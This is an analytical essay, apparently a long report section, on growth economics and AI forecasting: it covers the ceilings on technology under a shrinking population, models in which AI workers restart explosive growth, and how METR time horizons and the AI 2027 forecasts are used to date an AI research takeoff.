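If b = 3, L = 1, technology grows at 1 percent a year and the population shrinks at 1 percent a year, the fraction is 3 and the bracket is 4. The cube root of 4 is 1.59, so technology can never rise more than 59 percent above today's level. With Jones's alternative values of b = 2 and L = 0.75, the limit is 91 percent. In Romer's model, which optimistically assumes that ideas don't get harder to find, the limit is 172 percent.

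The next table keeps b at 3, L at 1 and initial growth at 1 percent, and varies the speed of the decline.

| Population decline per year | Population after 100 years | Technology ceiling above today | Years to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% of today's | 91% | 86 |
| 1% | 37% of today's | 59% | 49 |
| 2% | 14% of today's | 36% | 28 |

Jones gives 85 to 133 years as the time to get halfway. That range matches a decline of half a percent rather than the 1 percent he uses for the ceiling. Half a percent is also close to the average decline between 2053 and 2100 in the UN's low-fertility scenario.

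For the first few decades, technology growth would be only slightly slower if population shrank than if it merely stopped growing. After fifty years, growth would fall from 1 percent to 0.4 percent with a constant population, and to about 0.3 percent with a population shrinking by 1 percent a year. Most of this early slowdown happens because ideas keep getting harder to find and the number of researchers no longer rises to compensate. In the long run the difference is larger. With a constant population, technology would be 59 percent above its starting level after a century and would keep improving, while with a shrinking population it would never quite reach that level.

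In the GovAI talk *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, Jones remarks that having slightly more or slightly fewer than two children makes little difference to a single family. For the world as a whole, however, population and income both keep growing if average fertility is just above replacement, while income stagnates and the population disappears if it is just below.

Governments could try to raise birth rates, but Jones finds that they could act too late. Parents in his model don't consider that their children's ideas would benefit everyone, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A subsidy could correct this. But as population falls and knowledge builds up, each additional person adds less and less to what is already known. In his main example, once technology growth drops below about 0.1 percent a year, the benefit of another person is so small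 that even an ideal policy would let the population keep shrinking. That point is a long way off, and a society that acted while growth was still 0.25 percent could return to lasting growth.

The model assumes that knowledge is never lost. If a smaller population forgot some of what it knew, incomes would fall instead of levelling off. The model also assumes that the population declines forever. Jones doesn't present the result as a forecast, and he notes that groups with high birth rates could eventually become a larger share of the population and reverse the decline.

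### How much innovation is left

The economist Robin Hanson tried to estimate how much progress remains before such a standstill. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he assumes that the world produces innovations in proportion to the size of its economy. He expects population to peak in about thirty years and then fall, and the economy to shrink with it. Innovation would then slow to a halt and not restart until well after fertility recovered, which could take centuries.

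Hanson makes the simplifying assumption that the economy grows at its past rate until the peak and then shrinks at a constant rate forever. A shrinking economy produces only a finite amount in total, so it produces a finite amount of innovation. He asks how long an economy that kept growing would take to produce the same amount.

Let D be the doubling time of the growing economy and H the halving time of the shrinking one, and let both start at the same size. The shrinking economy's output over all future time is proportional to H. The growing economy's output over T years is proportional to D × (2^(T/D) − 1). Setting the two equal gives

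T = D × log2(1 + H/D)

Hanson puts D at 23.9 years, the average doubling time of the world economy since 1980. He uses the population's halving time for H, which depends on how low fertility falls. If the population halves every 60 years, H/D is 2.5 and T is 43 years. Adding the thirty years of growth before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation.

| Population halves every | Innovation after the peak | Total, with 30 years before the peak |
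|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 28 years' worth | 58 years' worth |
| 60 years | 43 years' worth | 73 years' worth |
| 120 years | 62 years' worth | 92 years' worth |

Hanson matches these halving times to world fertility rates of 1.05, 1.48 and 1.68 children per woman. The last figure seems to be a slip. If replacement fertility is 2.1 and a generation lasts 30 years, a halving time of 120 years corresponds to a fertility rate of about 1.77. A rate of 1.68 would halve the population in about 93 years. Using 93 years instead of 120 would lower the top of his range from 92 to about 85.

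A "year's worth" of innovation is the amount a year would bring if the economy kept growing at its past rate. The 43 years' worth after the peak would arrive over centuries, more and more slowly. Hanson thinks the totals are slightly too high, because a real economy would slow down before it began to shrink. Population might peak later than he assumes, and the remaining growth will be mostly in Africa, where he thinks people innovate less. He doubts that such corrections would change the answer much, and concludes that the world has 50 to 100 years' worth of innovation left.

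Hanson's method uses the same formula as Jones's, though it looks quite different. Both treat technology as depending on all the research effort ever made, with each further improvement needing more effort than the last. Hanson has the economy growing by 2.9 percent a year. If technology grows by 1 percent a year, each 1 percent improvement takes 2.9 percent more accumulated effort, so his b is 2.9, almost the same as Jones's 3. If technology grows for another thirty years and population then falls by 1 percent a year, both methods put the final level of technology at a little over twice today's. Their agreement is weak support for either, because both would be wrong if ideas turned out to be easier to find than they assume.

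Hanson makes an exception for AI. If machines as capable as people become cheap enough before the decline has gone too far, they can replace the missing workers and inventors, and the pause never comes. He expects this deadline to be hard to meet. AI would miss it only if it needed more than about sixty years' worth of innovation at the past rate. That looks unlikely given how fast AI has improved in recent years, although machines that can cheaply replace every kind of worker are harder to build than software that reasons well.

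Jones has allowed for the same exception since his paper on shrinking populations, and he now gives it more prominence. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he still describes American growth as stable at about 2 percent, but considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate it. The semi-endogenous model allows for this. It ties progress to population only because research has always needed people, and if machines can do research too, N can grow while population falls.

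## The view that AI could replace the missing people and restart acceleration

AI that does human work could replace people in the feedback loop that once made growth accelerate. More output would fund more AI systems, those systems would find more ideas, and the ideas would raise output again. Davidson argued for this in 2021. Economists have since worked out how much human work AI would have to take over, and how cheaply, before growth sped up.

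### Workers that output can buy

Davidson starts from the premise behind Kremer's model that any number of people can use the same idea at the same time. Twice as many workers and machines can therefore make twice as much with existing designs. If the designs also improve, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

Whether increasing returns speed up growth depends on which inputs an economy can buy with its output. Suppose it invests a fixed share of output in adding to its stock of inputs. If doubling the stock multiplies output by 2.2, the ratio of investment to the stock rises by 10 percent, and so does the stock's growth rate. Doubling machines alone raises output by far less than that, so growth accelerates only if the economy can also use its output to get more workers and ideas.

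AI could supply the missing workers. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that do any job for less than a person costs. The labour supply would then be people plus robots, and a richer economy could build more robots, so labour could again grow with output, as it did before birth rates fell. The argument also works if AI is treated as equipment. Handing out more laptops raises output until nobody is left to use the extra ones, but that limit would not apply to laptops that did the work themselves.

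Davidson thinks explosive growth would require AI to rapidly automate a very wide range of tasks in producing goods and services, doing research and putting new technology to use. In one model he discusses, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and growth stays high only if automation keeps advancing or covers every task.

He found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible by 2100, because in the semi-endogenous model growth accelerates if AI can do research and most other work, and fades if people remain the only researchers. He found steady growth of 2 percent until 2100 harder to justify, since research effort would have to keep rising at about its past rate.

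Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century above 10 percent. He thought AI had more than a 30 percent chance of becoming capable enough in time, and that if it did, explosive growth had more than a one in three chance of following. The 30 percent estimate dates from June 2021 and looks low after five years of rapid progress in AI. That progress has done less to change the one in three estimate, which is mostly a judgement about economics.

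### How much of the work AI must do

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI turned the argument into a condition that economists can check against data. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that growth is hyperbolic if

r + m > 1

Here r is the returns to research, the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. The term m covers all the other inputs that output can buy. If these inputs grow by 1 percent while technology stays the same, output grows by m percent.

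The condition comes from following an improvement around the loop. Suppose technology improves by 1 percent. Output rises by a total of 1/(1 − m) percent, which is more than 1 percent because the extra output buys more inputs, and these raise output further. If output funds research, research effort rises by the same percentage, and technology eventually improves by a further r/(1 − m) percent. Each round is larger than the one before if r/(1 − m) > 1, which rearranges to r + m > 1.

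Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be 0.32, based on Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy, so m has to exceed 0.68. If firms pay each input what it adds to output, m is also the share of income that goes to accumulable inputs. About a third of income now goes to machines and buildings, and the rest goes to workers. To bring m up to 0.68, AI would have to do a little over half of the work that people now do in production, as well as all the research. This assumes that each task keeps a fixed share of total spending as AI takes it over.

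Natural resources would keep m slightly below 1 even if AI did everything. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts natural resources' share of income at under 5 percent. The table applies the condition to four economies, with r = 0.32 in each.

| Economy | m | r + m | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming economy where more food means more people | 0.67 | 0.99 | Almost constant |
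| AI does all research and people do the other work | 0.33 | 0.65 | Slows unless population grows |
| AI does all research and half the other work | 0.67 | 0.99 | Almost constant |
| AI does all work and natural resources earn 5 percent | 0.95 | 1.27 | Accelerates |

The first row shows Kremer's model with ideas as hard to find as they are today, which roughly cancels the acceleration. In that model, a third of output depends on land. Land matters much less today, so a feedback loop through AI would be stronger than the old loop through people.

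Davidson considers the objection that growth stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find, and that smaller families had little to do with it. He replies that in several growth models, growth would still have accelerated in the twentieth century if population had kept rising with output. The last row suggests why, since it would be the same with people in place of AI.

Meeting the condition doesn't mean that growth accelerates quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu's equations imply that the growth rate is proportional to Y^B, where Y is output and

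B = (r + m − 1) / (1/b + m)

As before, b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With b at about 3.1 and m at 1, B is 0.24, less than half of Roodman's estimate for the past 12,000 years. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 18 percent. If growth were still 3 percent when AI took over all work, it would take about 120 years to reach 30 percent. Explosive growth this century would therefore have to come mainly from a jump in growth when AI workers first become available, and the size of that jump depends on their price.

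### The price of an AI worker

To estimate the jump, Erdil and Besiroglu leave out new ideas altogether. In this second model, technology stays fixed and the economy invests in AI workers and ordinary machinery. Using figures for the US economy in 2019, they find that output grows by at least 30 percent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

If the human brain performs an estimated 10^15 calculations per second, software as efficient as the brain would need about $15,000 worth of computing, at 2023 prices for AI chips, to do one person's work. At that price, it is enough for the economy to invest 20 percent of its output, a saving rate that Western countries have often reached.

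The answer changes a great deal with the price.

| Cost of an AI worker | What it assumes | Saving rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $3,750 | Chips four times cheaper than in 2023 | 8% |
| $15,000 | Chip prices of 2023 | 20% |
| $115,000 | The same, plus a $100,000 robot | 83% |
| $150,000 | No robot, but the brain does ten times more calculations | 100% |

Chip prices for a given performance have been halving about every two and a half years, so the first row corresponds to a date about five years after the second. The robot price is a 2015 figure for an industrial welding machine. Many AI workers wouldn't need a body, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but the table shows how much depends on these two assumptions, since an economy can't save 83 percent of its output.

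The formula also leaves out depreciation. If AI systems and machines lost 30 percent of their value each year, the saving rate would have to be 40 percent rather than 20. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that some East Asian countries have saved that much. The 40 percent figure is probably more realistic, because Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a chip lasts three years when they estimate computing costs.

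After going through nine objections, they put the probability of explosive growth this century at between 33 and 66 percent, or "about as likely as not", if AI can do nearly all human work. They consider anything below 20 percent unreasonably low. Their case is strongest for work that needs only a computer, and much of the remaining doubt is about how soon robots become cheap.

### Automating production or automating research

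AI may learn to do research long before it can run factories and building sites, or the reverse. Trammell and Korinek compare the two cases in their review and find that automating production matters more than automating research.

If AI and robots can do all the work of making things, machines can build more machines without more workers. Suppose a machine produces goods worth half its own cost each year, and its owner reinvests four fifths of that output. The stock of machines then grows by 40 percent a year, less whatever wears out. This requires no new ideas, so output could grow quickly even after technology had reached the ceiling that Jones calculated for a shrinking population. If technology keeps improving, each machine builds more machines each year than it did the year before, and the growth rate itself rises.

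Scarce natural resources would slow this down but not undo it. If resources earned 5 percent of income and technical progress were steady, output would eventually grow 20 times as fast as technology. Today, with machinery earning a third of income, output grows about 1.5 times as fast as technology, not counting population growth. Technical progress of 1 percent a year would therefore produce output growth of 20 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent.

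Machines would not have to keep improving to replace human workers. Trammell and Korinek argue that if anyone can build a machine that does all human work, at whatever cost, rising wages will eventually make it cheaper than hiring people. Better AI would mainly make this happen sooner.

Automating only research does much less in the long run. Output still needs people, so better technology raises the research budget only proportionally. Growth then accelerates only if r is above 1, and r is about a third for the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek calculate that long-run technology growth would rise from a third to half of the population growth rate. If population grows by 1 percent a year, that means 0.5 percent instead of 0.33 percent. Both rates are zero if the population is constant.

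One reason r might be higher for AI is that the average researcher may have become less able as more people have gone into research, whereas a company can run as many copies of its best AI model as it likes. One estimate of r that allows for this is 0.6. With the same population growth, long-run growth would then rise from 0.6 percent to 1.5 percent, which is a large improvement but not an acceleration.

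The period just after automation could be much more dramatic. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The computing power of these chips has been doubling every ten months, so even a small share of it could multiply research effort within a few years. Some of that effort would go into better robots, so other parts of the economy might soon be automated too.

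When AI does both research and production, growth is hyperbolic in nearly every version of the semi-endogenous model that they consider.

Economic statistics show no sign yet of AI restarting acceleration. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus looked for changes that should come before a growth explosion, such as a rapidly rising share of investment going to information technology, and didn't find them. Trammell and Korinek report the same result using figures up to 2025. This is evidence against an explosion already building up in factories, but weaker evidence against one that starts in research, which could advance far before it affected output.

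### Research fields that speed one another up

Using a single value of r treats all research as one activity, although the returns differ widely between fields and progress in one field often helps the others. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built a semi-endogenous model of a network of such fields in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In each field, ideas get harder to find, and AI can take over some of the research.

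Automation strengthens two feedback loops in the model. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and their progress helps the first. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if the two loops together overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

A simplified network with three fields shows how the loops add up. Let the amount of research AI can do depend on how efficient its software is, how efficient its chips are and how much money goes into chips, and let that money rise in proportion to output. Now suppose AI's research capacity grows by 1 percent. In a field where AI does a share f of the research, total research effort rises by f percent, and technology there eventually improves by r × f percent. Improvements in software and chips add directly to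 AI's research capacity. Improvements in all other technology add to it by raising output, and they count 1.5 times because some of the extra output goes into machinery and raises output again. With the number of human researchers held constant, growth is explosive if

(r × f for software) + (r × f for chips) + 1.5 × (r × f for everything else) > 1

If the total is above 1, a 1 percent rise in research capacity leads to a further rise of more than 1 percent.

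The next table uses rough values for r. The value for chips comes from Bloom and colleagues' data on Moore's law, where research effort grew a fifth as fast as chip density. For software, Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate slightly above 1, which the table rounds down.

| Field | r | Share of research done by AI | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Chips | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
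| Everything else | 0.32 | 5% | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 1.27 |

With these values, software research alone is exactly at the threshold, and a small amount of automation in chip design takes the total well past it. Software's r could fall to 0.73 before growth stopped being explosive. Most of that margin comes from chips, whose r of 5 may be too high, since some of the progress in chips probably came from advances in other industries. The economic loop adds very little while AI does only 5 percent of other research.

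Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

The time can be this short because software already improves quickly. Trammell and Korinek cite a review that found that the computing needed for a given AI ability has roughly halved each year, so software efficiency has roughly doubled each year. If the next doubling takes one year and each later one takes five sixths as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into six years. The world economy takes about 23 years to double at its present growth rate, so with the same shortening it would reach a singularity in about 140 years.

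The figure is sensitive to how quickly the doubling time shrinks. By the same arithmetic, the singularity would be ten years away if each doubling took 90% as long as the last, and twenty years away if each took 95% as long. Small errors in the estimated returns to software research could easily produce a difference that large. Those estimates come from years in which AI companies also greatly increased their use of computing power, so they may overstate how much researchers contributed.

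The result also assumes that AI does all software research from the start. The six years begin at that point, and the simulation doesn't predict when it will come. Tasks that AI can't yet do could hold back the rest, although Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. The result doesn't require population growth. The network provides much stronger support for the general claim that a little automation in many fields can be enough to make growth accelerate than for any particular number of years.

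### From equations to dated scenarios

To put dates on an acceleration, a forecaster has to say when AI will be able to do each kind of work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that anyone can run online with their own assumptions. It links three models:

1. Investment in chips and in hardware and software research increases the computing power available for AI, after allowing for better software.
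2. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of human tasks, and run more copies of itself on each.
3. AI, people and machinery produce output, and part of the output goes back into AI.

The simulation sets investment each year to maximize people's consumption over time. Users can change how much computing full automation needs, how costly it is to expand chip production quickly, and how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. They can also limit the size of AI training runs to see how regulation would affect the timing.

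GATE leaves out improvements in technology outside AI, so it omits the part of Davidson's argument in which AI speeds up research across the whole economy. Epoch AI left these improvements out partly because including them would often produce hyperbolic growth, which makes the best level of investment very hard to calculate. Growth in GATE comes from building more AI workers and machines and making AI more efficient. Models of this kind usually predict that growth levels off once AI does all the work.

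For that reason, GATE may underestimate how fast growth could become. Its dates for automation could be too early, because it assumes that computing power is enough and ignores shortages of training data. It also ranks all tasks on a single scale of difficulty and doesn't treat physical work separately, though AI has advanced more slowly there. The dates depend most on the amount of computing needed for full automation. Users can't get that number from growth economics, so they have to take it from evidence about AI.

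## The view that takeoff should be dated from trends in AI itself

Forecasters who hold this view extend trends in computing power or in what AI systems can do, rather than trends in world output. They want to date a takeoff in AI progress, usually the point when AI can do AI research without people. Explosive growth in GWP might follow years later. Their data cover a far shorter period than Roodman's, but what they measure is much closer to what they want to predict.

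### From the price of computing to the cost of training

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known early forecast of this kind. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, starting with the punched-card machines of 1900. The number had grown through five successive technologies, and its doubling time had shrunk from about three years to about one. Kurzweil put the human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020. He expected the machines built in 2045 to be a billion times as powerful as all human minds combined. He dated the singularity to that year because he thought machines of that power would transform human life, not because his curve becomes infinite then.

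The hardware forecast was too optimistic. At the 2023 chip prices that Erdil and Besiroglu used, $1,000 buys about 7 × 10^13 calculations per second, roughly 150 times fewer than the forecast 10^16. If the price of computation keeps halving every two and a half years, $1,000 won't buy that much until about 2040. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has held up much better. He has said 2029 since 1999, when few researchers expected it so soon, and some of the forecasts below are now earlier. Chips improved more slowly than he expected, but AI companies made up for it by spending billions of dollars on a single system.

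In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She based her estimates mostly on biology. Her low estimate was 10^24 calculations, the number a brain does in about thirty years (10^9 seconds), assuming 10^15 per second. Her high estimate was about 10^41, the number done by all the animal brains in evolutionary history. She spread her probability over these and several estimates in between, then projected when someone could afford that much computation, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

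Cotra's largest error was probably in her forecast of algorithmic progress. She expected the computation needed for a given ability to halve every two to three years, but *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites an estimate of eight months for language models. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement to a quarter, while halving every eight months cuts it to less than 1 percent. Cotra now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A 2026 Mother Jones article, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, quotes her recent remark that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

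In 2023, Davidson added a feedback loop to Cotra's framework. In his model, AI that can do part of the work of designing chips and software speeds up progress in both, so AI can take over the next part sooner. He measured progress in effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by software efficiency. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain from one AI model to the next as the extra computing that would have produced it without better algorithms. Davidson's central guess was that AI able to do all cognitive work would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of it. He gave even odds that going from 20 percent to all cognitive work would take less than three years.

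Lermen's figures allow a rough check. The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months and algorithmic efficiency every eight, so effective compute doubles every 1/(1/7 + 1/8) = 3.7 months. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, which take a little over four years without help from AI. Achieving this in three years would require an average speed-up of about 40 percent, which seems modest if AI is taking over the research. However, the seven-month figure covers all AI chips, and the largest training runs may not grow at the same pace. Nobody can score Davidson's forecast yet, because it isn't clear whether AI has passed the 20 percent mark.

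### How METR measures a time horizon

A forecast based on computing still needs a guess about what a given amount of computing will be able to do. In 2025 METR introduced a measure that tracks abilities directly. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR finds it in five steps:

1. METR assembles tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest in the original set took about a day's work.
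2. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. METR pays them extra for speed or success and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.
3. AI systems attempt the same tasks with no time limit.
4. For each system, METR fits a curve that shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 percent.
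5. METR plots the horizons of the leading systems against their release dates and fits a trend. The slope gives the doubling time.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are. A system with a five-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person five hours in twenty minutes, and it can't necessarily replace a person for five hours of ordinary work.

Another weakness is in the human times, which make hard tasks look shorter than they would if everyone had worked until they succeeded. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains that METR's average leaves out failed attempts, in which people gave up, gave a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

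The choice of success rate makes an enormous difference. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the horizon of that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. METR's curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two published figures imply that s is about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The same curve also gives horizons for success rates above 50 percent.

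| Success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since earlier systems already completed nearly every task that takes a person less than four minutes. But a company that needs work to be right nine times in ten would find the headline figure of almost five hours misleading.

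A forecaster turns a horizon into a date by choosing a target and counting the doublings needed to reach it. Suppose a system has a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, and the target is a working month of 167 hours. The target is 10.4 times as long, so reaching it takes 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 24 months if it doubles every seven.

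### How fast the horizon is growing

METR first reported a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the set of tasks and got almost the same long-run figure, 196 days. For models released since 2023, however, the change of tasks alone shortened the doubling time by a fifth, from 165 days to 131, or 4.3 months.

The recent trend has so far been a better guide than the long-run trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster says he or she had guessed that the best 50 percent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had reached five.

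Some forecasters argue that the faster trend is temporary. AI companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers were right. They could raise that spending very quickly because it started so low. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* treats this as a one-time gain that moves the long-run trend forward by less than a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending. By November 2026 there was little sign of this slowdown.

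The time-horizon scale may account for part of the speed-up. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A system that can do 2-minute tasks can therefore soon do 30-minute ones, so its horizon rises quickly without much improvement. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes far more improvement than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

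Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives figures that fit this finding. The company's best model had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. In the first year the horizon doubled 4.5 times, or once every 2.7 months, and much of that rise was within Fithian's easy stretch. In the second year the rise was entirely above that stretch, and the horizon doubled three times, or once every four months. So a doubling time of four months looks sound for recent Anthropic models, and the steeper rise of 2024 doesn't look like a good basis for a forecast.

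Measuring the newest systems is harder, because few tasks are too long for them to complete and METR often has to guess how long people would need. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

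METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike much real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares estimates from test scores with records of what AI does inside AI companies. On real tasks, AI reaches 80 percent success only for work that takes a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths estimated from test scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long generally skilled programmers take, while a company's own experts know the code and may be up to ten times faster.

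Naam adds that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than forecast. Whether it is depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures gives the following rough horizons.

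| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50 percent success rate, the time horizon on real research tasks has nearly the same doubling time as on METR's tests, but starts much lower. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon hardly grows, because the agents got much better at long tasks but still often failed at short ones. These numbers are approximate, since the fit uses only two points for each month and researchers may have given the agents different work in October. Still, the results suggest that forecasters should consider how hard it is to check AI's work. The 50 percent horizon is relevant when failed attempts are easy to spot and repeat, but when mistakes go unnoticed, even the 80 percent horizon overstates the length of tasks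 that agents can be trusted with.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of the forecasts behind it extended the trend in METR's time horizons to the length at which an AI could replace the best programmers. The group considered steady exponential growth but also gave substantial weight to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

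The shrinking intervals add up to a finite time, as they do on the hyperbolic curves fitted to world output. The total here is ten times the first interval, so if the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The table shows how many months it takes to reach longer horizons, starting from 16 hours.

| Target | Doublings | Every 7 months | Every 4 months | First in 4 months, each 10% shorter |
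|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| One working year | 7.0 | 49 | 28 | 21 |
| A thousand working years | 16.9 | 119 | 68 | 33 |
| Infinite | no finite number | never | never | 40 |

In the first row, the shrinking intervals save only two months, so a year of data would barely distinguish the last two columns. The shrinking matters far more for distant targets.

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the forecast at length, objecting that the faster curve reaches infinity by construction and that neither theory nor past data gave much reason to choose it. AI's present abilities also hardly affect the result. With a first doubling of four months, a horizon of one minute would reach infinity in the same 40 months as a horizon of 16 hours. If the doubling time stayed at four months, starting at one minute instead of 16 hours would delay every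 target by more than three years.

Eli Lifland, who worked on the forecast, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that could do anything a person can do, however long it took the person, would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible, the horizon has to reach infinity at some date, which an exponential curve never does. Longer tasks may also require fewer and fewer new skills. Going from a one-minute task to a two-hour one means learning to plan, but someone who can manage a one-year project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-year one.

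Lifland's argument seems right about the shape of the curve. It also implies that an infinite horizon at 50 percent success is less dramatic than it sounds, because AI would only be keeping up with skilled people on tasks of every length. But the argument doesn't justify assuming that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. At 5 percent, the singularity would be 80 months away instead of 40, and the data up to 2025 were too noisy to distinguish the two rates.

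The group, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced the forecast with its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model ties each doubling of the horizon to an amount of effective compute, so a slowdown in chips or research delays the later doublings. It also separates writing code from choosing which experiments to run. In the model, AI must be good at both before it can do research alone. Users can still choose to make each doubling easier than the one before. The first results put the automation of coding several years later than the original forecast.

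The dates have since moved earlier again, following a report by METR. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as saying in November 2026 that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, now seems likely to happen "in 2027 after all". The AI Futures Project, in its latest update, considers it more likely than not that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability for 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved by years in both directions within about twenty months, which suggests how uncertain each one is.

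### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and staffing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their conclusions.

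The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates by combining many test scores into one number, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of calculating this gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. From all the evidence together, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

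Results like this depend on when the analyst assumes faster growth began. An earlier analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, used scores that included Claude Mythos Preview, a large advance in April 2026. On those scores, growth rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the faster period began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos Preview. That reading is harder to defend when unreleased models are included, because progress stayed fast after the jump.

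Naam's rule of thumb for converting the index into time horizons is that about five points correspond to one doubling at 80 percent success. Growth of 15.5 points a year then means a doubling every 3.9 months, close to METR's measured trend, and 28.8 points a year means one every 2.1 months. If the rule still holds, going from 16 hours to a working month would take about 7 months at the faster rate instead of 14. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in a year, a sharper change than *AI 2027*'s curve implies. On that curve, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, starting from four months, so the pace takes 20 months to double.

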